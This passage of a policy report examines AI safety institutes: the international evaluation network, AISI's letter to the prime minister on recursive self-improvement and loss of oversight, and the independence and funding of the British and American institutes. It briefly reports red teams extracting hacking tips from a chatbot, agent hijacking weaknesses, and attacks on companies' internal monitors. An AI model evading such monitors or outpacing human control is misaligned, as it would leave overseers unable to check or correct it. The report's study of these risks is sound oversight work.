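The members met in San Diego in December 2025 and published eight points of agreement in February 2026. They agreed that evaluators should decide what a test is for before they build it, and should choose whether to measure a model's best performance or its performance in normal use. Evaluators should also consider different languages and cultures, state how uncertain their results are, and check the quality of those results, for example by reading transcripts. Their reports should describe each evaluation separately, give enough detail for others to repeat it, and explain the main findings in terms policymakers can understand.

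Few evaluators would object to anything on the list, but following it is harder. The July 2025 exercise predates the list, and Seah and colleagues did not name the models they tested, so an outsider could not repeat their work exactly.

The network also published five open questions:

- whether an evaluation should start from a "risk model", an account of how the ability it measures could lead to real harm
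- what evaluators should put first when money, staff and time are short
- how much they should publish about dangerous abilities
- how flexible a template for evaluation reports should be
- how to test a whole AI system, including its tools and filters, as well as the model inside it.

Three members had offered answers by the time the network met in Seoul in July 2026, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible, except about material such as weapons-related test questions and new jailbreaks. France's institute proposed that evaluators first ask which decision a test will inform and what result would change it, then run a quick, cheap test to see whether a longer one is worthwhile. Singapore's institute recommended testing whole systems in realistic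 settings and examining both the result and how the system reached it.

France's answer is probably the most useful to a small institute because it gives a reason not to run a test. If no plausible score would change a minister's decision, the staff can work on something else.

At the same meeting, the network presented its first guidance document, on automated tests of language models. It plans to focus on agents next. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* found no published joint exercise after July 2025, so the network's public test results are more than a year old, although its guidance is more recent.

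### Secrecy, access and national priorities

The published exercises relied mainly on public test questions and open-weight models, which all ten members could use without revealing secrets or asking a developer's permission. But governments most need to know about unreleased models and dangers such as biological weapons. An institute may be unable to share results from such tests, or even the questions, with every other member. Institutes may be sharing some of this material privately, but the public cannot tell.

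Members also have very different roles. Kenya's institute wrote ten of the fraud tasks, scored the Kiswahili answers and helped to analyse the hacking results, but it ran none of the models in the language strand or the July exercise. An institute that runs no models can dispute the scoring but cannot check whether the model was set up correctly. Even Britain, which has better access than most, had to wait for access to new American models in September 2026, reportedly at the White House's request.

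The members also want different things from the network. When Britain became coordinator, DSIT (2025), the British science ministry, said the mission was to "make trust the foundation of progress". The American centre, in its account of the network, cites the need to "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". These aims need not conflict when members are discussing how to calculate a margin of error, but they could easily conflict if a joint test found a serious fault in an American model that Washington was promoting abroad.

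The United States missed the July exercise but has not withdrawn from the network. The hacking strand used an American version of Cybench. CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting and said the preliminary consensus there reflected many of its own efforts, including its draft guidance on benchmarks. The United States has therefore influenced the network's methods more than one would expect from its attendance.

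### China's position

China is not a member, although its companies make many of the best open-weight models. Australia's institute scored the Mandarin answers in the language strand, and Canada's scored the Cantonese ones. This scoring can show how a model responds in those languages, but it doesn't draw on what Chinese officials and researchers know about how people in China use AI and which harms have occurred there.

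China's nearest equivalent to the institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which launched in February 2025 and represents China in discussions with foreign institutes. It is a coalition of existing organisations, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, rather than a single government laboratory like AISI. A foreign institute would therefore probably have to run any joint test with one of the association's members.

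Chinese and foreign experts have some contact. China signed the declaration at the Bletchley summit in 2023, and Chinese researchers have contributed to international reports on AI safety. But the association does not appear to have published a joint test with any member of the network. The British and American institutes used the public model files when they tested Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's models, and nothing in their published accounts suggests that a Chinese institute took part.

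A joint test with China, modelled on the language strand, would carry little security risk because that strand's questions and models were already public. Chinese testers could correct the Mandarin translations, and both sides could see whether they got the same scores. Hacking and biology would be much harder to include, since even a test question can reveal what a government is worried about. The main obstacle to a language test is probably political, because the American centre presents the network partly as a way to counter authoritarian influence.

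## How findings reach decisions and how independent they are

Most institutes cannot order anyone to act on their findings. They can tell the developer privately, publish, advise ministers or give evidence to a regulator. Much of this happens out of public view, so it is often hard to tell whether a finding made a difference. How far people can trust what an institute publishes depends partly on who can withhold its reports, cut its budget or dismiss its director.

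### Faults that companies fix in private

In 2026, AISI's red team, which attacks models to find their weaknesses, got hacking tips out of OpenAI's then-newest ChatGPT chatbot in about six hours, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. The team shares such results with the company concerned. "They try to fix it, report something back to us," said Xander Davies, who leads the team.

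In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The weaknesses could have let an attacker take control of the systems the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. The link between a government test and a safer product is unusually clear in this case, although the public has only OpenAI's statement as evidence that the fix worked.

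Totals of vulnerabilities found are less informative. Cavanaugh and Camilleri take their figure of dozens from the annual report of the science ministry, which has an interest in AISI's success. A count also leaves out how serious the vulnerabilities were, how many the companies fixed, and how much AISI's feedback, as opposed to the companies' own work, has made safeguards harder to break.

AISI has also tested the monitors that frontier companies use internally by attacking them, and published early lessons in July 2026. Such feedback could matter more as companies rely on unreleased models, because customers can't notice when an internal monitor fails.

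Private feedback works best when the company wants the fault fixed as much as the institute does. A company can repair a software bug in a day at little cost. But if the remedy is to delay a launch or remove a popular feature, the company may decide to accept the risk, and the public may never hear that the institute advised otherwise.

### What published results have changed

In its *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, the UK government said it would use AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* to inform policy decisions and guide its work with developers. Particular decisions are difficult to trace to the report, as is common with broad surveys of evidence.

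The influence of tests of individual models is easier to trace. AISI published its findings on Claude Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely, The Indian Express reported. The advice the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave organisations after the Zero Energy results is probably the best public example of a published result leading to official action. But the NCSC had helped review the test network's security, so it did not have to wait for the report.

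A published trend can also influence a decision months later. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that Burnham's November 2026 warning about AI drew on AISI's estimates of how fast the length of cyber tasks that models can complete was doubling. AISI had already published the estimates and its method, so outsiders could check this part of the case.

### Why regulators have made little use of the tests

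There appears to be no public case of a regulator acting against a company because of an institute's test. In August 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, said it was monitoring the hacking incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic and regularly engages with both companies, IT Pro reported. It gave no indication that it was using AISI's findings. The EU AI Office, which does both testing and enforcement, has so far relied on requests for documents.

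One reason is that regulators enforce particular laws. Data protection law sets no limit on how well a model may attack a network, so a high score on a cyber range does not show that a company has broken that law. A regulator that fined a company would also have to defend its decision in court, where the company's lawyers would want to examine the test. They might ask to see test questions that have to stay secret, or object that the institute had tested a version of the model that customers never used.

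Companies would also share less with AISI if its results could be used in an enforcement case. The new regulator proposed by the UK Parliament's business committee would therefore have to decide in advance which AISI findings it could use.

### AISI's letter to the prime minister

On 29 November 2026, AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote a four-page letter to Burnham. Advice to ministers usually stays private, but the institute published this letter the next day at Burnham's request. He answered questions that day from the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that examines the prime minister's work.

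The letter is about AI systems that help build their successors. In "recursive self-improvement", a system would design a more capable one without human involvement, and that one would design the next. De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that, on the current course, AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They also saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

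The danger they described can arise without full automation. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than a company's staff can check, the company has to give some of the checking to other AI systems. A fault that these systems miss can affect the next model, which may help build and check the one after. Inc. Russia reported that AISI thought the use of AI in research could speed up progress substantially as early as 2027.

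AISI based the letter on three years of its own research and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent organisations. Besides the rise in research led by Claude, it reported that AI played a substantial part in more than 90% of Anthropic's research work, although the company had not yet recorded a fully autonomous process for developing a new model. At OpenAI, the agents directed by the average researcher did the equivalent of almost six eight-hour days of work each day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. In September, at OpenAI's customer prices, those agents would have cost about twice as much as the researchers' pay, excluding shares.

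These figures are good evidence that companies are giving AI much more work. They are weaker evidence that research is going faster, because they mostly measure how much work agents do, not what it produces. Six days of agent work may include several failed attempts at the same experiment. The price comparison does not show what the agents cost OpenAI to run or whether their work was worth the money.

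A study by the evaluator METR, which had extensive access to Anthropic, comes closer to measuring the results. It found that by October 2026 the company was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a blog post by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, relays the objections that Anthropic had removed a good deal of data from the study's public version and that its spending on computing power had been growing even faster, which might explain much of the improvement.

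Better data would help distinguish between these explanations. The RAND paper *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies do not systematically report how much of their research is automated, how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much AI-generated ideas contribute to improvements.

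AISI acknowledged that it did not know when progress would accelerate, or by how much. A shortage of computing power or new training data could slow progress, as could AI's difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results. The letter gives ministers a good reason to prepare for a loss of control, but no date or probability for one. Burnham told MPs about this uncertainty, but his own statement that the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point" was more definite than AISI's advice.

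### The four guardrails and the promised standards

Burnham called for urgent international agreement on four "guardrails", which 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* set out:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about what they know and report incidents quickly, so that governments and the public learn of the risks.
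- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

Britain holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Burnham wants G20 members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI at their summit on 27 and 28 November that year. He also set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and offered AISI's expertise to other countries.

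AISI is to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Its letter had promised drafts within weeks, but there was no sign of them in early December 2026. The closest thing available was the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). This statement, from 12 October, sets out the practices that AISI thought developers most urgently needed. AISI hoped these could later inform formal standards but said it was not seeking to impose requirements on developers.

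The letter probably strengthened a policy that the prime minister had already chosen. In a speech on 22 September, Burnham had committed Britain to working towards principles and standards for the most capable systems, and the October budget had increased AISI's funding. The letter also gave him a technical authority to cite when he presented the policy to MPs and other governments.

He also cited recent cyberattacks. The attack that forced Britain's work and pensions ministry to take services offline in November appeared to have involved AI tools, and the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined. These attacks are a reason to improve cyber defences quickly, but they have little bearing on whether AI will soon build its own successors. A reader of the government's announcement could easily take them as evidence that it will.

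None of the guardrails yet places a legal duty on a developer. Stuart Harvey, who runs a data company, told ITPro that Britain should not need developers' permission to look inside their systems and should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country. Nuala Polo, the Ada Lovelace Institute's UK policy lead, had earlier said that the government's October pledges contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. She added that even the incident reporting under consideration might apply only to the victims of an attack, such as hospitals and power companies.

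Burnham's proposed compact also depends on the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, but the US government has rejected the idea. President Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. Some of the developers may be easier to persuade. In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published principles for legislation that included testing, audits and independent evaluators, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

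The timetable may be the biggest weakness, because at the pace AISI has measured, models could complete far longer cyber tasks by the time of the Manchester summit. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait until then to act.

### Whether to act before the evidence is complete

The *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this kind of problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early on thin evidence may adopt useless or harmful measures, but if they wait for strong evidence, the harm may arrive before they are ready. AISI's cyber findings of December 2025 were out of date within four months, which shows how little time governments may have.

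Bommasani and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2025 that governments can make the dilemma less severe with policies that are based on evidence and also produce more of it. Governments can encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose more about their safety practices, track harms after release and protect independent researchers who investigate models in good faith. Such rules can be worthwhile even if the danger turns out to be small, because officials need the data to find that out.

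In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) are more suspicious of calls for evidence. They point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation for years by insisting that the science was not settled. A high standard of proof also favours risks that are easy to measure and have happened before, so new or diffuse risks may get little attention because there is not yet a good way to study them. They conclude that regulators should begin with rules that help people identify and study risks.

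The two papers therefore recommend similar first steps, but Casper and his co-authors make the stronger point about who controls the evidence. Companies' records contain much of the evidence governments lack. When a company declines to share those records and then argues that the evidence is too weak to justify regulation, it is partly relying on a shortage it created. METR's study of Anthropic shows how hard this is to avoid. The company allowed more access than most, but its redactions still prevented outsiders from fully checking the result.

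There are also good reasons to be wary of acting on a frightening possibility. *Iron Makes Iron* warns that alarm about self-improving AI could lead to policies that treat any use of AI in AI research as dangerous, although researchers have long worked this way. Such policies could also ban progress in fields such as biomedicine and ignore the costs to economic growth and national security. The paper still supports laws that keep people in practical control of AI development. It therefore disagrees with AISI mostly about how likely the danger is and how much ordinary research the rules should cover.

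In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest how governments could choose measures under this uncertainty. A measure should concentrate on AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. It should have few drawbacks, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research never becomes dangerous. It should also avoid putting careful companies and countries at a disadvantage or creating a regulator prone to misuse. Fist and Khan are not certain that slowing AI development would do more good than harm, but they want governments to be able to slow it if necessary.

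Their third criterion is probably the most useful. A duty to report how much research is automated takes a company some staff time, and a government can repeal it if the data are reassuring. Stopping a large training run could cost a great deal and help a less careful competitor, so it needs much stronger evidence. By this reasoning, AISI's letter already justifies compulsory reporting but not, on its own, a general halt.

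Governments can also put off decisions by gathering more evidence, since there is always another study to wait for. They could reduce this risk by deciding in advance which results would lead to which actions. Fist and Khan propose this for automated research. The government would define the thresholds at which such research is likely to become dangerous, and companies that passed one would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest work to safety or to spreading existing AI. Institutes could design tests for these thresholds, but setting them is a political decision, which ministers will find easier to make before a particular company's product is at stake.

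### The American centre in 2026

Governments can rely on this kind of advice only if an institute is free to give it even when it is unwelcome. In 2026 the US centre had frequent leadership changes, little money and growing ties to the White House.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April | The administration hires a director and dismisses him within days; his replacement resigns after a few months |
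| 25 June | A House committee approves a bill to establish the centre in law |
| 23 July | The centre publishes its assessment of Kimi K3 with AISI |
| August | Congress begins asking why the centre has stopped publishing its assessments of AI systems |
| 16 October | The centre's joint guidance on AI incidents appears |
| 8 November | The Associated Press (AP) reports that the centre's officials have been asked to report informally to the White House |

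After the second director left, the head of NIST also served as the centre's acting director, according to the AP report carried by ABC News. An acting director can keep the work going but is poorly placed to resist pressure or plan several years of research, especially while running a much larger agency.

OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more support and increase its $10 million annual budget. A company may sincerely want a competent government tester, but it may also prefer dealing with one familiar federal body to following rules from 50 states. An institute is in an awkward position if it needs the companies it tests to lobby for its budget.

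AP's statement that the centre had stopped publishing its research is too broad. The centre stopped publishing reports on how safely particular systems performed, but other work still came out. In October it wrote the incident practices with the NSA and CISA, drawing on its experience of running secure tests of frontier models, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The DualChem benchmark came out the same month through the centre's partnership with Scale.

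This is still a serious loss. Guidance on incidents gives everyone the same general advice, whereas an assessment can show that a named product has a fault. Customers, foreign governments and other researchers need such assessments to check what a developer claims.

The public does not know why the reports stopped. Companies may have objected, the White House may have intervened, or the centre may have had too few staff and nobody with the authority to approve publication. The White House did not respond to AP's specific questions about the centre. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) noted that the White House had also decided in August not to release its new framework for evaluating frontier AI. Outsiders could therefore see neither the government's test results nor the framework it used to judge models.

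### The case for being close to power

Two former officials described the informal reporting to AP, speaking anonymously to protect current staff. Critics told AP that the White House might politicise the centre's decisions, and that officials might alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. There is no public evidence that anyone has done so.

Others welcomed the arrangement because it could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. An institute may be independent but have no effect if nobody in power listens to it. If a test shows that a model can hack into banks, the people who can coordinate a response across the government work in or near the White House. A small centre several levels down in the Commerce Department could struggle to reach them in time.

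Britain's experience supports this argument, because AISI has kept publishing while having direct access to the prime minister. When it published the *Trends Report*, its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's adviser on AI, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The November letter went straight to the prime minister, whom MPs questioned about it the next day.

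An institute can therefore be close to a leader and still be independent, provided that the leader does not also decide which results the public may see. AP compared AI testing with car safety, where government researchers crash cars into walls, analyse the data and share it with the public. The agency that runs those tests also belongs to the executive branch, but its results are useful to buyers because it routinely publishes them, including the bad ones.

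The informality of the American arrangement is itself a problem. If the president's office formally supervised the centre, Congress could ask who had given an instruction and why. Informal conversations may leave no record, so a scientist who softened a report after one might find it hard to prove that anyone had asked for the change.

### AISI inside a ministry

In October 2026 the British government announced an additional £120 million for AISI as part of its budget, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Mint reported that AISI had received £240 million in 2025 and had an annual budget of about £66 million. The new money would cover nearly two years of spending at that rate. It is worth roughly $160 million, or 16 years of the American centre's current allocation.

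A larger budget helps AISI keep skilled staff and pay for slow, expensive tests, but it does not make AISI independent. The institute is part of the government and has no law of its own to protect it, so in 2025 Kyle, then the minister responsible, could rename it and narrow its agenda without a vote in Parliament. He promised in a letter to keep both Houses informed of its work, but he has since left the post, and his successors could drop that promise more easily than a legal duty.

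AISI has a good record of publishing awkward findings. It reported that its own test had let agents act on the live internet, and that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*, AISI published the Zero Energy results on 1 December, the day after its letter, and said it had no evidence that the acceleration in cyber capabilities would slow.

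However, these findings embarrassed AISI or the companies, and the letter supported a policy that the prime minister already favoured. A harder test of AISI's independence would be a finding that a system the government had just bought was unsafe, or that a minister had described a risk wrongly. There is no well-known public case of AISI contradicting a minister in this way. This may only mean that ministers have followed its advice, but the public cannot tell. AISI's current openness depends on ministers wanting people to hear about AI risks, and another government might not want that.

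### The House bill and other protections

The main American proposal is a bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican member of the House of Representatives, to establish the centre in law. The bill would also rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

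An authorisation sets out what Congress intends to allow, but a separate spending law has to supply the funds. Obernolte himself called $20 million insufficient for the centre's responsibilities. He proposed raising the amount to $100 million and removing a limit on how many technical experts the centre could hire, but withdrew both amendments because nobody yet knew the right numbers. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also supported a higher figure and promised to work on it.

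The committee's unanimous vote suggests that the centre has support in both parties. A law would make the centre much harder to abolish, or to redefine by press release as Lutnick did in 2025. But the bill's future may depend on a larger dispute over state AI laws. Obernolte was also working with a Democrat, Lori Trahan, on a draft that would combine the centre's legal status with limits on many of those laws. Members who want to protect the state laws might then vote against the centre even though they support it.

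Legal status would not by itself have prevented most of what happened in 2026, because a centre established in law can still lose its director within days and leave its reports unpublished. Congress could give the director a fixed term, such as five years, and require the administration to state a reason for any dismissal. The courts might not enforce these limits, since recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. Even then, the limits would make a dismissal more visible and more politically damaging, though they would not stop a director from resigning, as the second one did.

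An institute that knows its budget for several years can hire specialists who would not leave a company for a one-year post, and it has less reason to fear that an unwelcome report will reduce its funding. Britain's large single payments provide some of this security. The American authorisation to 2032 would provide less, because Congress would still decide the amount each year.

Publication rules would probably do the most good. They could require an institute to publish a summary of every evaluation within, for example, 60 days of the model's release. The developer could correct errors and ask the institute to remove trade secrets, but could not veto the report. If the institute withheld a result for security reasons, it would have to announce that the result existed and name the official who made the decision. Legislative committee members with security clearance could read the full version.

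Companies that share models voluntarily might cooperate less under such a rule, so a smaller requirement would be a sensible start. Each institute could publish a list of the models it has tested, with the date and subject of each test and whether a report is available. Outsiders could then see what the American centre's more than 40 evaluations covered. The list would reveal no jailbreaks and few commercial secrets. With such a list, Congress could have noticed before August that the reports had stopped.
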